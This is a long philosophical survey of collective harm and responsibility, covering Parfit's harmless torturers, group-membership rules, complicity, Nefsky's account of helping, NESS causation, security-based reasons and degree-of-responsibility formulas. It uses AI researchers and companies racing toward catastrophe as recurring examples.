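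A Harmless Torturer does less to each victim than a pincher does. If we consider his victims one at a time, the harm to any one of them could not justify killing him to stop him from pressing the button. If we add up what he does to all thousand, he causes as much suffering as an old-fashioned torturer, and killing him may be as easy to justify. Which comparison is right depends on whether many small harms can together outweigh one large harm, which is disputed.

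McMahan imagines a thousand murderers who attack one person in such quick succession that killing any one of them would extend the victim's life by only a second or two of terror. He thinks that even a murderer has a right not to be killed if his death would do no good at all. Stopping one torturer out of a thousand leaves the victims with 999 turns instead of 1,000. If that makes them no better off, McMahan's view implies that the torturer also has a right not to be killed.

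Stopping all thousand torturers would help the victims, and killing each one might do some good as part of that. McMahan sees a difficulty in reasoning this way about the attackers in his own example when they are only minimally to blame. Killing one attacker is effective only if the defender also kills the others. Whether a defender who acts permissibly will kill the others depends on whether they are liable to be killed, and that depends on whether killing them would be effective. McMahan says this "seems viciously circular". The same problem may also arise for a defence against the torturers.

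In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021), McMahan suggests that someone who is about to do a tiny amount of harm to each of many victims is sometimes liable to be killed and sometimes not, which can depend on how others are acting, among other things. In the Bad Old Days, a torturer's liability didn't depend on his colleagues, because he put his own victim in agony whatever they did. McMahan thinks that liability, unlike desert, depends on whether harming the person would achieve anything, so two people could act equally wrongly and only one of them be liable to be killed. His view therefore doesn't refute Parfit's claim that the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as the torturers in the Bad Old Days.

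## Judging what the group does together

Suppose 1,000 torturers each press a button. No single press seems to hurt anyone, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought this was enough to make each torturer's act wrong. Under his set-of-acts principle, an act that harms no one may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, a person may have a duty to do something that benefits no one, because it is part of a set that does. Parfit thought any plausible moral theory should accept this, including theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences.

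For gradual harms, Parfit adds a condition about belief. Each torturer acts wrongly if he knows the facts and expects enough of the others to press their buttons too. A torturer who presses his button believing that the others won't press theirs is therefore not guilty on this ground, even if all 999 of them do.

A principle that judges people by what they do together needs a rule for deciding who belongs to the group, because every act belongs to countless sets of acts. Suppose two gunmen kill a man. If the gunmen and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but nobody thinks Astaire helped to kill him.

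### Who belongs to the group

Parfit's rule is that the people who together caused a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same time and either bullet would kill him, he survives only if neither fires, so the group is the two gunmen. Including someone uninvolved, such as Fred Astaire, would make the group larger than necessary.

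The rule also explains Parfit's verdicts on two versions of a case in which X poisons a man and Y kills him before the poison can work. If Y meant to kill the man in any case, the man survives only if both X and Y act differently, so both belong to the group. If Y kills him only as a side effect of saving somebody else, and only because he is already dying, then X could have saved him alone, so X alone makes up the group. Chappell points out that, on this view, it matters whether a person would have done the same thing if the others had not been about to cause the harm.

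Suppose that three people each slip a dose of poison into a man's tea, and any two doses will kill him. He survives only if at least two of them hold back, so any of the three pairs could have saved him. Since the pairs are the same size, none is the smallest group, and the rule, read strictly, picks out nobody. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where five people stand on a platform and four would be enough. Any of ten pairs could have prevented that rescue by staying away.

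If n people contribute equally and t of them would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, at least n − t + 1 would have had to hold back to prevent it. With 100,000 contributors and a threshold of 60,000, any 40,001 of them could have prevented it by holding back together, and there are astronomically many such groups.

An obvious fix is to include everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. This correctly condemns all three poisoners, but it fails when some people contribute more than others. Suppose A and B each pour in two doses, C and D pour in one each, and three doses are fatal. A and B could have saved the man by holding back, and no other pair could have, so this fix excludes C and D even though they also poisoned his tea. A better fix is to include everyone in any group that could have prevented the harm, but only with all of its members. A, C and D form such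 a group, as do B, C and D, so all four are now included and Astaire is still left out.

This version also answers a common excuse in a race, that a company was only reacting to its rivals. If three AI companies each build a dangerous system only because at least one of the others is doing so, then any two of them could have ended the race by stopping together. Each company belongs to two such pairs, so none can blame its conduct entirely on its rivals.

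People who would have contributed if needed are harder to classify. If a chemist takes a weapons job that nine other applicants would willingly have taken, the research stops only if all ten refuse. The nine then seem to belong to the group that made the weapons, even if they never worked on them.

Groups can also be too large. In one of Parfit's desert cases, a water cart for wounded men holds a thousand pints and is already full when you arrive with another. If you pour yours in, a pint runs down the drain. But once you have poured, the men would have had just as much water without any one of the earlier altruists' pints. Parfit therefore judges people by what they had reason to believe. The others were right to pour because they didn't expect you, but you knew the cart was full and had no reason to add anything. Parfit states this rule only for benefits. If it also held for harms, a gunman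 who knew that another man was certain to fire would have no reason to hold back, and the set-of-acts principle would fail in the case Parfit designed it for.

### Does taking part matter in itself?

Parfit introduced the principle to correct the mistake of assuming that when effects make an act right or wrong, they must be the effects of that act alone. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson, 2004) discusses two critics. Frank Jackson thinks the supposed mistake is a truism, because an act's effects can only be the effects of that act. Ben Eggleston agrees about the wording but thinks Parfit was right to look beyond the single act. He objects that Parfit must then give moral weight to merely taking part, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. Parfit had argued that an unneeded fifth rescuer achieves nothing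 by joining the other four. If joining a rescue is worth nothing in itself, Parfit needs to explain why joining a killing is bad in itself.

Petersson replies that the critics have overlooked a third possibility. An act may matter because it makes a difference to the harm, because of how it relates to other people's acts ("mere participation"), or because it has some other causal relation to the harm. Each gunman's own act put a lethal bullet into the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. So an act can be wrong because of its effects while making no difference to whether anyone dies, and Parfit's examples don't require us to value participation for its own sake.

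This also excludes the reserves from the group, since they sold insurance and did nothing that led to any weapons. And it explains how strangers can form a group. The crews who empty a fishing ground may never have met, and are connected only by what they did to the fish.

The drawback is that the group plays a much smaller role in Petersson's account than in Parfit's. For Petersson, each shot is wrong because of its own tendency to cause the death, and that same tendency makes it a member of the set. Petersson admits that it is hard to say what it means for one particular act to have such a tendency.

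### Can a group do harm if none of its members does?

The philosopher Neil Feit has defended a version of Parfit's idea, which he calls "plural harm". Several events together harm someone if they are the smallest group of events such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred. Feit speaks of events because the group can include bad luck as well as people's actions. In one standard example, Batman has a fatal heart attack at the moment a flaming cannonball hits him.

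Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects with a story in which he sends a paper to the "Journal of Over-Determination". The journal rejects anything that either of its two reviewers dislikes, and both dislike his paper. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, neither reviewer harms him. Feit would say that the two reports together harm him. But in the story, each reviewer would have rejected the paper whatever the other said. So if they had not *both* rejected it, one of them still would have, and he would be no better off, which means that by the same standard the two together don't harm him either.

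The argument depends on the difference between "if neither had rejected it", which describes a world with two friendly reports, and "if they had not both rejected it", which describes one with at least one friendly report. Feit's principle uses the first. Petersson says that the second captures the difference the pair made, and that people confuse the two because "together" suggests co-ordination. Feit compares plural harm to four people carrying a boat, but the carriers depend on each other, and the cannonball did not depend on the heart attack.

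Petersson is right that a defender of plural harm has to give up the idea that harming someone always makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but giving it up may be reasonable. Suppose three companies are each certain to build a system that ends humanity. A government that can close only one of them should ask what happens if that one stops. Governments considering a treaty that could close all three should make the comparison with a world in which none of them builds it. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first is about the effect of one company and the second is about the effect of all three together.

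Petersson allows that people can act wrongly, and be jointly responsible for the victim being worse off, even if neither they nor their group harmed anyone in his sense of the word.

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) went further and withdrew the whole appeal to groups, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now separates what would be best given all the facts from what a person ought to do given the evidence, and says that blame depends on the evidence. If the two gunmen fire together by coincidence, each has every reason to think that his shot will kill a man who would otherwise live, and we can condemn each of them without mentioning the other. If they agreed beforehand, and neither would have fired without the agreement, then each made the death more likely by agreeing.

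In the remaining case, the gunmen have no agreement but know about each other. If there is any chance that the other will hold fire, each should hold fire too, since this can't make things worse and might save a life. If there is no chance, Parfit considers their possible motives, such as following orders or wanting to spare the other the burden of being the only killer. He says acting on such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. This is much weaker than his view in 1984, when he thought it absurd to deny that both gunmen acted wrongly.

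Parfit also came to doubt that it matters whom one acts with. Suppose a torturer's nephew visits on a holiday and presses the button once, when the machines are already halfway up. His uncle tells him that lightning turned them up. If 500 torturers actually did it, the victims are in the same state and the press has the same effect, so Parfit sees no reason to object to the press more in one case than in the other. This is convincing as a claim about the victims' pain, but many people will still feel that it is worse to add to what torturers have done than to what lightning has done.

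### Answering for what one joins

*Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010) develops a view that supports this feeling. Its main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. About 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part, so each could tell the survivors that he had made no difference to their suffering.

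Kutz thinks each airman is still responsible for the firestorm because he intended to do his part in the raid. This "participatory intention" is enough to make him accountable for what the group did, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). An American at home in Iowa at the time has no such connection to Dresden, however strongly he supported the war.

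This comes close to holding each person responsible for all of it, but it doesn't follow that each airman deserves the same punishment as someone who burned down a city alone. As the post explains the view, he should respond to the connection with something more like regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. An airman who said he didn't care what happened, since he had no effect on the number killed, would be missing something important about his own life.

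Kutz's principle covers the harm a group causes as well as the wrong it does, and the natural reading is that people must intend to join the project but need not intend its results. If they had to intend the harm itself, hardly anyone would be complicit in an industrial disaster. Suppose the Dresden crews had been aiming at railway yards and the firestorm was a side effect. They would still have intended to take part in the raid. Similarly, presumably nobody at an AI company intends to wipe out humanity, but on this reading an engineer who means to do her part in building a powerful model would answer for what the model does, at least if she could have seen the danger.

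The principle gives less guidance when people share no project. The engineer doesn't intend to contribute to a rival company's work, and may hope it fails. Drivers who warm the climate aren't acting together, and neither are crews who separately empty a fishing ground. If people are responsible for a harm only when they make a difference to it or join a common project, then nobody is responsible for the loss of the fish when half the boats would have been enough to cause it. Kutz treats accountability for such unstructured harms separately, as more problematic.

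### Adding to the total

In 2020, the philosophers Jan Willem Wieland and R. van Oeveren proposed a kind of participation that needs no shared intention. They start from Kagan's distinction between the outcome we care about and an "underlying dimension" that people's acts add to, such as the water in the cart or the carbon dioxide in the air. You participate in causing an outcome if your act adds to the underlying dimension and enough other people add to it that the total causes the outcome. Wieland and van Oeveren think this alone gives you a reason to join groups that do good and to stay out of groups that do harm. Their account would cover the drivers, the fishing crews, and an AI researcher whose results contribute to a whole industry's progress.

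Nefsky tests the idea with a case in which one person's contribution is plainly useless. Two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Three people could help: A has a five-dollar bill, B has ten dollars and C has only a quarter. Together A and B can buy three bars, and adding C's quarter would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys only three. C would have added to the underlying dimension, the money in the machine, and so would count as a participant in feeding the hikers. But it is hard to believe that C morally ought to put the quarter in.

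In Nefsky's other case, which involves harm, Dr. Evil and his henchman are flooding a canal to drown Austin Powers, who can't swim. You slip into the water to try to save him, and your body raises the level by an amount that could not possibly matter. Because you have added to the water, you are a participant in the drowning. Wieland and van Oeveren could say that the chance of a rescue outweighs this, but Nefsky denies that your participation counts against getting in at all.

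Even if adding to the total did matter, she argues, it wouldn't explain what we want explained. Someone with a full pint could pour a single drop into the water cart, keep the rest and still count as a participant. If everyone did that, the wounded men would stay thirsty. She objects similarly to using Kutz's view as advice. Someone who thinks their pint is useless won't see pouring it as "doing their part", and if expressing solidarity is enough, they can keep the water and hold up a banner instead.

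Nefsky concludes that any good answer must include a reason to do with influencing the outcome. She supports this by comparing two versions of the desert case. In the original, the men's relief depends on how many people pour. In the other, Bill Gates has installed a reliable machine that will fill the cart however many people pour. Surely there is more reason to pour in the original, but on Wieland and van Oeveren's account, the reason is the same in both. Wieland later revised the view so that the reason grows stronger as the group's effect becomes more certain, which makes it strongest when nobody can change the outcome.

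A participation theorist might answer that the theory concerns guilt by association, which needn't depend on being useful. Nefsky allows that there may be reasons to stay out of an inevitable harm, and that the chemist George may have such a reason to refuse weapons work, but she thinks that is a separate problem. As long as people can still prevent the loss of humanity's future, a researcher needs to know how one person's decision bears on preventing it, and can't learn this just from the fact that the person took part.

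### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) looks for a rule that considers outcomes without treating each person in isolation. In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers measure how good the result is.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

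If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the result is 6. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have produced 0. Both have therefore done what act-utilitarianism requires, which is to choose the act with the best consequences in the circumstances, even though they would have produced 10 by both pushing. Regan shows that no traditional version of utilitarianism guarantees the best achievable outcome regardless of how many people follow it.

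Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results, then does their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If Poof is willing, both should push. If Poof won't push whatever Whiff does, Whiff shouldn't push either and should accept an outcome worth 6, as the online summary *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with a similar idea. Harrod thought that before people join a good practice that not everyone follows, they should check that it is still worthwhile when only the conscientious take part.

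Parfit thought the complicated theory unnecessary. In practice, Whiff and Poof can each see that 10 is the obvious goal, and each can expect the other to see it too. Only bad information would make them fail, for instance if a convincing prankster told each of them that the other wasn't going to push. A rule of ignoring such information would sometimes help people, but Parfit thought it would do more harm than good over many cases.

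Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, summarise an argument by Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen that appeals to a co-operative attitude risk describing a different situation from the one people are in. If the attitude also realistically involves sacrifices, it may not be obligatory. For example, a researcher who spends a year looking for willing colleagues may find very few, and could have spent that year on something else.

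### A block of 500

Regan's co-operators have to identify each other. Under some theories of rational choice, people can take each other's decisions into account without identifying each other, on the grounds that those who reason alike will choose alike. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, including news about what similar people will do. Under functional decision theory, you should choose as if you were deciding what conclusion your way of reasoning gives to everyone who uses it. Under causal decision theory, by contrast, you should consider only what your own act causes.

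Suppose that 10,000 researchers work on advanced AI, contributing equally, and that a catastrophe will occur if at least 9,700 of them continue. If only you resign, 9,999 remain and the catastrophe still happens. Preventing it takes at least 301 resignations, which would leave 9,699 people. Now suppose that you and 499 others have the same evidence and values, work through the same argument, and so reach the same conclusion. If the argument leads you all to resign, 9,500 people remain and there is no catastrophe. The block of 500 is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides the outcome, although no single member is.

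A causal decision theorist will object that your resignation doesn't make anyone else resign. If the other 499 resign, 9,501 people remain if you stay and 9,500 if you go, which is too few either way. If the other 499 stay, enough people remain whether or not you resign. So your choice changes nothing, just as neither gunman's does. The reply is that this compares situations that won't arise. You won't stay while the other 499 leave, because whatever persuades them will also persuade you.

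Your colleagues' choices needn't match yours perfectly. Suppose that 350 of the others will resign if you do, and only 50 if you don't. Then 9,649 people carry on if you resign and 9,950 if you stay, and the threshold still lies between those numbers. If only 250 would resign with you, 9,749 would carry on and the catastrophe would still occur. Real colleagues' choices may be far from matching, because people differ in savings, families, visas and views about the danger, and those who find the same argument persuasive don't all act on it. Copies of a single computer program would match much more closely.

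It is also a mistake to assume that people who reason alike should all *do* the same thing. Regan changes the numbers so that the result is 3 if Whiff and Poof both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they must act alike, they should push and get 3, but the best plan is for one to push and the other not to. Even a shared coin toss policy doesn't fully close the gap. If each pushes with probability p, the average result is

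3p² + 4 × 2p(1 − p) = 8p − 5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.8 and comes to 3.2. The 500 researchers might likewise do best if most resign and a few stay to watch for danger. To arrange that, they would need to talk to each other or have some way of telling their roles apart, and identical reasoning alone doesn't provide either.

The block also has to be large enough to change the outcome despite what everyone outside it does. If employers recover 85.5% of the lost work by hiring replacements, as in the earlier illustration, then 500 resignations remove the work of only 72.5 people. The total stays above 9,900, and bringing it below 9,700 would take about 2,070 resignations. If 9,700 researchers will carry on whatever anybody else does, the other 300 can all resign without preventing anything. Under Regan's rule, the 300 would then treat the choice of the 9,700 as given and look for the best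 plan still open to them, which might be to make the systems safer or to persuade some of the 9,700.

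## Being a cause without making a difference

If 9,700 researchers are certain to carry on, the other 300 can't prevent the catastrophe by resigning. But if all 10,000 carry on and the catastrophe happens, those 300 will have contributed to the dangerous systems just as everyone else did. It would be odd not to count their work as a cause, and odder still to say that nobody's work was a cause, on the grounds that no single resignation would have changed the outcome. Lawyers faced the same problem in cases about fires and pollution, and legal theorists devised a test for it.

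### Seven factories on a river

Suppose seven factories each poured one barrel of waste into a river on the same night, and five barrels were enough to kill the fish. If any one factory had held back its barrel, the other six would still have killed the fish, so no single factory made a difference.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed looking at smaller sets of conditions, and in the 1980s the American law professor Richard Wright developed their idea into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause of an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that really existed and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. The outcome itself needn't have depended on that condition.

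To test factory A, put its barrel in a set with those of B, C, D and E. Five barrels are sufficient. Remove A's barrel and the remaining four are not, so A's barrel was a necessary element of a sufficient set, and A was a cause. F and G also polluted the river, but nothing in the test obliges us to include them. The same reasoning works for every factory, so all seven were causes. There are 21 ways to choose five barrels out of seven, and each factory appears in 15 of them. (Some numerical measures of responsibility start from counts like these.)

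The test still excludes bystanders. Five barrels plus Fred Astaire's dancing would kill the fish, but so would the five barrels without the dancing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had published a similar idea in 1965, under which a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) treats the two tests as different formulations of the same intuition.

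Pre-emption is a problem, as when Y kills a man before X's poison can work. The poison, the man's drinking it and the lack of an antidote seem sufficient for his death, and the poison is a necessary element of that set. So X's poison counts as a cause of death, although it never took effect. Wright answered that a set is sufficient only if the whole process it describes took place. Here it didn't, because death by poisoning requires the man to be alive when the poison reaches his heart, and Y had already killed him.

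That gives the right verdict, but the test was supposed to identify what killed him, and now we have to know which process killed him before we can apply it. We can't drop the requirement either. An employer determined to fill a weapons job and one willing applicant are together sufficient for the research to go ahead. If ten people apply, each one's willingness is a necessary element of such a set, so without the requirement the nine rejected applicants would all be causes of the weapons. The computer scientist Judea Pearl tried to use formal causal models to make ideas about necessity and sufficiency precise, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* counts dozens of later papers that try to improve on the result. The river case is easier because all seven barrels reached the fish.

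### Helping

Even if the factory was a cause, its manager can ask what good it would have done to keep the barrel back. Nefsky answers that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. But she doesn't think every cause helps. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo recounts her example of a driver who finds a parking meter already paid up to six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and puts in more money. The police see a time later than six and don't give the driver a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason she doesn't get one, but it was superfluous, since she was never going to get a ticket for having too little money in the meter.

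Suppose that an act of some kind could be part of what causes an outcome. On Nefsky's account, it is not superfluous if three things are possible when the person acts:

1. The outcome will occur.
2. The outcome will fail to occur.
3. It will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in this way.

Adding a pint of water for the thirsty men in the desert passes the test, as long as it is still undecided whether enough people will pour. Voting is another example. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, suggests that many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton saw their vote as a small but real step towards getting her elected. She doubts that they were imagining a tie, and thinks they were right that their vote could be such a step without one.

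With harms, a person can help by holding back. The fish survive if at least three of the seven factories keep their barrels. While it is still undecided whether three will, a manager who keeps a barrel back could help to save the fish. This is true even if the other six then pour theirs and the fish die. As Asker explains the account, whether an act does help depends on what happens, but the reason to do it depends only on whether it could help at the time.

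The reason no longer applies once the outcome is certain either way. If five barrels are already in the river, holding back a sixth can't help save the fish. If three factories have shut for good, holding back a barrel can't help either, because the other four can't kill the fish between them. But a manager should be careful about which outcome is certain. Asker points out that some climate change will happen whatever we do, but people can still help make it less severe. Similarly, holding back a sixth barrel might shorten the time the river stays poisonous.

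"Possible" in Nefsky's conditions has to mean more than imaginable. If everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, people might die in the crush, but Nefsky denies that this gives anybody a reason to avoid the street on an ordinary day. She would need to say more about how likely an outcome must be to count as possible. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that enough colleagues will resign can't tell from Nefsky's conditions whether resigning could help.

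This account underlies Nefsky's view that we have an "imperfect" duty to keep our emissions low enough over time. She borrows the term from Kant. Such a duty suits acts that people repeat for years, but it is less clear what it would mean for somebody who decides only once whether to release a dangerous system.

### What if the others were machines?

Fanciullo replaces the other 9,999 people in the desert case with a single machine, which will pour in either 9,999 pints or none. Adding your pint now looks pointless, because each man will have either almost a full pint or a single drop. Yet Nefsky's conditions seem to hold, because the men may go on suffering partly for lack of water.

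She could reply that the third condition is about a lack of *acts*, and machines don't act. So Fanciullo imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to pour as one of the people was. If only acts count, you have no reason to add your pint, although its effects and the chances of success are the same as before. He then puts everyone on Earth except you in the desert, where they will die without enough water. On that view, you still have no reason to pour.

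In another version, the other people don't intend to give up their water, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may well fall and spill it into the cart. On Nefsky's account, you still have a reason to add yours, because spilling water is something they do, even if they don't mean to. Fanciullo finds this reason weaker than the one in the original case. He suspects that if it matters who else might contribute, it matters because of what they intend, which Nefsky's account doesn't explain. He admits that he is relying on intuition, and intuitions about such an unusual case are not very firm.

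Nefsky could accept that you should pour when there are 9,999 separate machines. The single machine is harder for her. Your pint seems pointless there because the others' total will be either 0 or 9,999, and one more pint doesn't matter in either case. But if she gives that explanation, she comes close to saying that a pint helps only if it might make a difference, which she set out to deny.

### One step closer

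Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) think in *Reasons for action* that Nefsky's account implies we have reasons that we don't have. Their counterexample is a game show. You and Sally stand on opposite sides of a wall, and at a signal each of you either raises a hand or keeps it down. If you both do the same, you each win a million dollars, and otherwise you get nothing. You both raise your hands and win. Sally might have kept hers down, and then keeping yours down would have helped. So on Nefsky's account you had a reason to keep your hand down, even though doing so would have lost you both the money.

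This objection concerns the reasons you have in light of all the facts, including what Sally does. Before the signal, you don't know what she will do, and the possibility that she will keep her hand down seems relevant to your choice. But an account of what people have most reason to do in light of the facts shouldn't imply that they should throw away a million dollars.

Their alternative depends on how secure an outcome is. Roughly, an outcome that occurs is more secure the more things would have to be different for it not to occur, and one that doesn't occur is more secure the fewer things would have to be different for it to occur. You have a reason to do one thing rather than another if the first makes some good outcome more secure and some worse outcome less secure.

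In their main example of harm, you, Vanessa and Walter each own a boat on a lake. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use a cheap toxic paint, and all three of you do. If you alone had chosen the safer paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed. But then only one more person would have had to choose differently to save it, instead of two. So each of you had a reason to use the safer paint.

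More generally, if everyone contributes equally and you stop, the number of others who must stop to prevent the disaster falls by one. In the river example, it falls from three to two. If there are 100,000 contributors and 60,000 are enough to cause the disaster, it falls from 40,001 to 40,000.

The account also covers gradual cases. Suppose that 6,000 other people pour their pints for the men in the desert. If full relief takes at least 9,000 pints, your pint reduces the number still needed from 3,000 to 2,999. If 1,000 pints or fewer would leave the men no better off, your pint also moves them one pint further from getting no relief. There may be no exact number of pints at which the men are fully relieved, but your pint is a step towards whatever number we pick. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this with flying into a cloud, where you can tell that you are getting closer even though the cloud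 has no sharp edge.

All this depends on which possibilities we consider. Gunnemyr and Touborg include every combination of choices open to the people involved. Someone who says "the other two were going to use the toxic paint anyway" holds the others' choices fixed. On that narrower view, the lake dies in every possibility considered, so nobody has a reason to use the safer paint. Gunnemyr and Touborg think people's intuitions waver because people switch between the two views.

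They defend the wider view with the principle that if a group brings about a worse result than it could have, at least one member must have failed to do what they had reason to do. The three boat owners are in the same position, so if one failed, they all did. The argument is appealing, but someone who believes that nobody is responsible in such cases will reject the principle, since it assumes that somebody went wrong.

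The security account separates having a reason from being a cause. In Touborg's theory of causation, a cause must affect how secure the outcome is and must also be connected to it by a genuine process. For a reason, Gunnemyr and Touborg require only an effect on security. This helps with the case of the poisoned man, where X had a reason not to use the poison because it made the man's death more secure, but the poison wasn't a cause because no process ran from it to his death.

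### When there may be no fact about who caused what

Gunnemyr and Touborg attribute a vague boundary to imprecise language, and say their argument also works if there is an exact boundary that we can't discover. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2026) considers a third possibility, that the facts themselves are unsettled. In that case, even someone who knew everything couldn't say at what point a pile of small contributions becomes harmful, or whether one more contribution plays any causal part.

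If so, it is hard to work out what people should do from a theory that bases responsibility on making a difference or on an act's expected outcome. The paper uses the idea of security to argue that people still have some moral reason not to make a harm more secure, even if doing so neither determines the outcome nor changes its probability in any straightforward way.

The security account suits this problem because it doesn't require us to establish first that an act was a cause. If a thousand torturers each turn the same dial by one notch, each turn definitely brings the dial closer to the top, and the top setting definitely causes agony. This reasoning is harder to extend to contributions that aren't alike. Suppose a researcher publishes a technique that others read about, discuss and partly adopt. If there is no fact about whether the technique advanced the field, there may also be no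 fact about whether publishing it was a step towards disaster.

### How strong are these reasons?

A reason to contribute can be too weak to matter. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that we need a theory we can use to choose between causes as well as to decide whether to contribute to any of them. For instance, it should explain why an evening spent getting out the vote in a close election is usually better than one spent arguing with hostile strangers on social media. They conclude that, other things being equal, our reasons must be proportional to expected benefits.

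Suppose you have one free evening and could spend it helping either of two campaigns. The first would save 100 lives, and your evening has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether it succeeds. The second would save 1,000 lives, but the chance is only 1 in a million. The expected benefits are 0.1 lives and 0.001 lives, so helping the first is a hundred times better in expectation. But the accounts so far give you no reason to prefer it, because both campaigns could still succeed or fail, so you could help either one and bring a good outcome one step closer.

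Nye and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring how much an act helps. A "production" measure is based on how much the act contributes to the outcome, as when each of seven equal barrels supplies a seventh of the poison. A "dependence" measure is based on the act's chance of making a difference. They read Nefsky as using a production measure that applies only while the outcome is open, and argue that she should use a dependence measure instead.

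She could do that, but her account would then be much closer to the expected-harm approach she wanted to replace. It would also be open to her own objection that expected harm sometimes gives reasons too weak to outweigh a minor convenience. Asker argues that her account already has this problem, because it can't supply weighty reasons in all the cases she wants to cover.

The security account is more open to objection. Gunnemyr and Touborg claim only that there is some reason to use the safer paint, and they deliberately do not say how strong that reason is. If Vanessa and Walter are certain to use the toxic paint, using the safer one yourself has no expected benefit for the lake, and a reason proportional to that benefit would have no weight.

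The same gap appears if we apply the account to Whiff and Poof, whose result is 10 if both push their buttons, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Suppose that neither pushes. Whiff had a reason to push, because his push was one of the two needed for the 10. He also had a reason not to, because pushing alone would have lowered the result from 6 to 0. Without weights, the account doesn't settle which reason is stronger. A careful engineer may face a similar choice if resigning would mean being replaced by a reckless one.

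Hindriks takes a middle position in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*. He thinks people are obliged to contribute only if the prospect of helping is good enough and they can sufficiently raise the probability of success. Gunnemyr and Touborg object to basing reasons on such prospects. If all three boat owners are unwilling to pay for the safer paint, each has poor prospects of saving the lake. If reasons depended on these prospects, none of the owners would have a reason to try, and the lake would die without anyone having acted wrongly.

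If people's reasons to act depend on the prospects of success, they can excuse each other by being equally stubborn. But if they don't, someone could have reason to spend a lifetime moving a hopeless campaign one step closer to success. For a person deciding how to spend limited time, the expected benefit seems the better guide. That doesn't mean the boat owners can use one another's stubbornness as a defence after the lake has died.

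### Is everyone a cause of everything?

The NESS test works well when the factories contribute equally, but suppose one factory pours in five barrels and a second pours in one. The five are sufficient alone and the single barrel is not, so the second factory doesn't seem to be a cause. We can count it as a cause by splitting up the first factory's barrels. Four of them and the second factory's barrel form a sufficient set, and the second factory's barrel is necessary to it.

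If we allow splitting, though, an angler who spills a teaspoon of the same waste is also a cause, because we can combine the teaspoon with just enough of the other waste to make exactly the five barrels needed. The quarter in Nefsky's vending machine is a cause too, because three granola bars cost $12 and we can combine the quarter with $11.75 of the other people's $15. If we forbid splitting, the angler no longer counts as a cause, but neither does the second factory.

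Katz accepts that a single purchase contributes causally to a wrong even when far more purchases than necessary have helped to bring it about. On this view, the remaining difficulty is how small the contribution is. Nefsky can say that the quarter is superfluous, since the hikers won't go hungry for lack of quarters. But her account helps less with the angler on a night when the fish might still survive. The fish might die partly because too few people kept their waste out of the river, and a teaspoon is waste, but there is no chance that they will die because too many people spilled teaspoons. Her conditions don't settle whether to describe the angler's act as releasing waste or as spilling a teaspoon.

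On the security account, people have reasons only to do things that are open to them, so nobody today has a reason to go back and prevent slavery. This limit still leaves a very large number of people with some slight reason to act differently, and the account's defenders may not mind that.

A long list of causes is more worrying if being a cause is enough for blame. Gunnemyr holds that a person is to blame for an outcome only if a poor quality of will, such as not caring enough about the harm, was among its causes. So the angler who trips and spills a teaspoon may be a cause of the fish's deaths without being to blame for them. A manager who pours in a barrel because he doesn't care about the fish can be to blame, even if the other six barrels would have killed them anyway.

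## Putting a number on one person's responsibility

The manager who pours a barrel of waste into the river and the angler who spills a teaspoon may both have caused the fish to die, but most people would say the manager contributed far more. A yes-or-no test can't record that difference. For about twenty years, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed formulas that can, and most of these formulas give each contributor a number from 0 to 1.

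### How far from decisive?

The best-known formula comes from two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper that first appeared in 2003. They start with everything as it actually happened and ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on this one person's act. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is

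1/(k + 1).

If the act wasn't a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of them had voted for the rival, the majority would have been 6–5 and any of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote was 6–5, each of the six is decisive without any other change and scores 1, while the five who voted for the loser score 0. The scores don't have to sum to 1. They total 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and 6 after the 6–5 vote.

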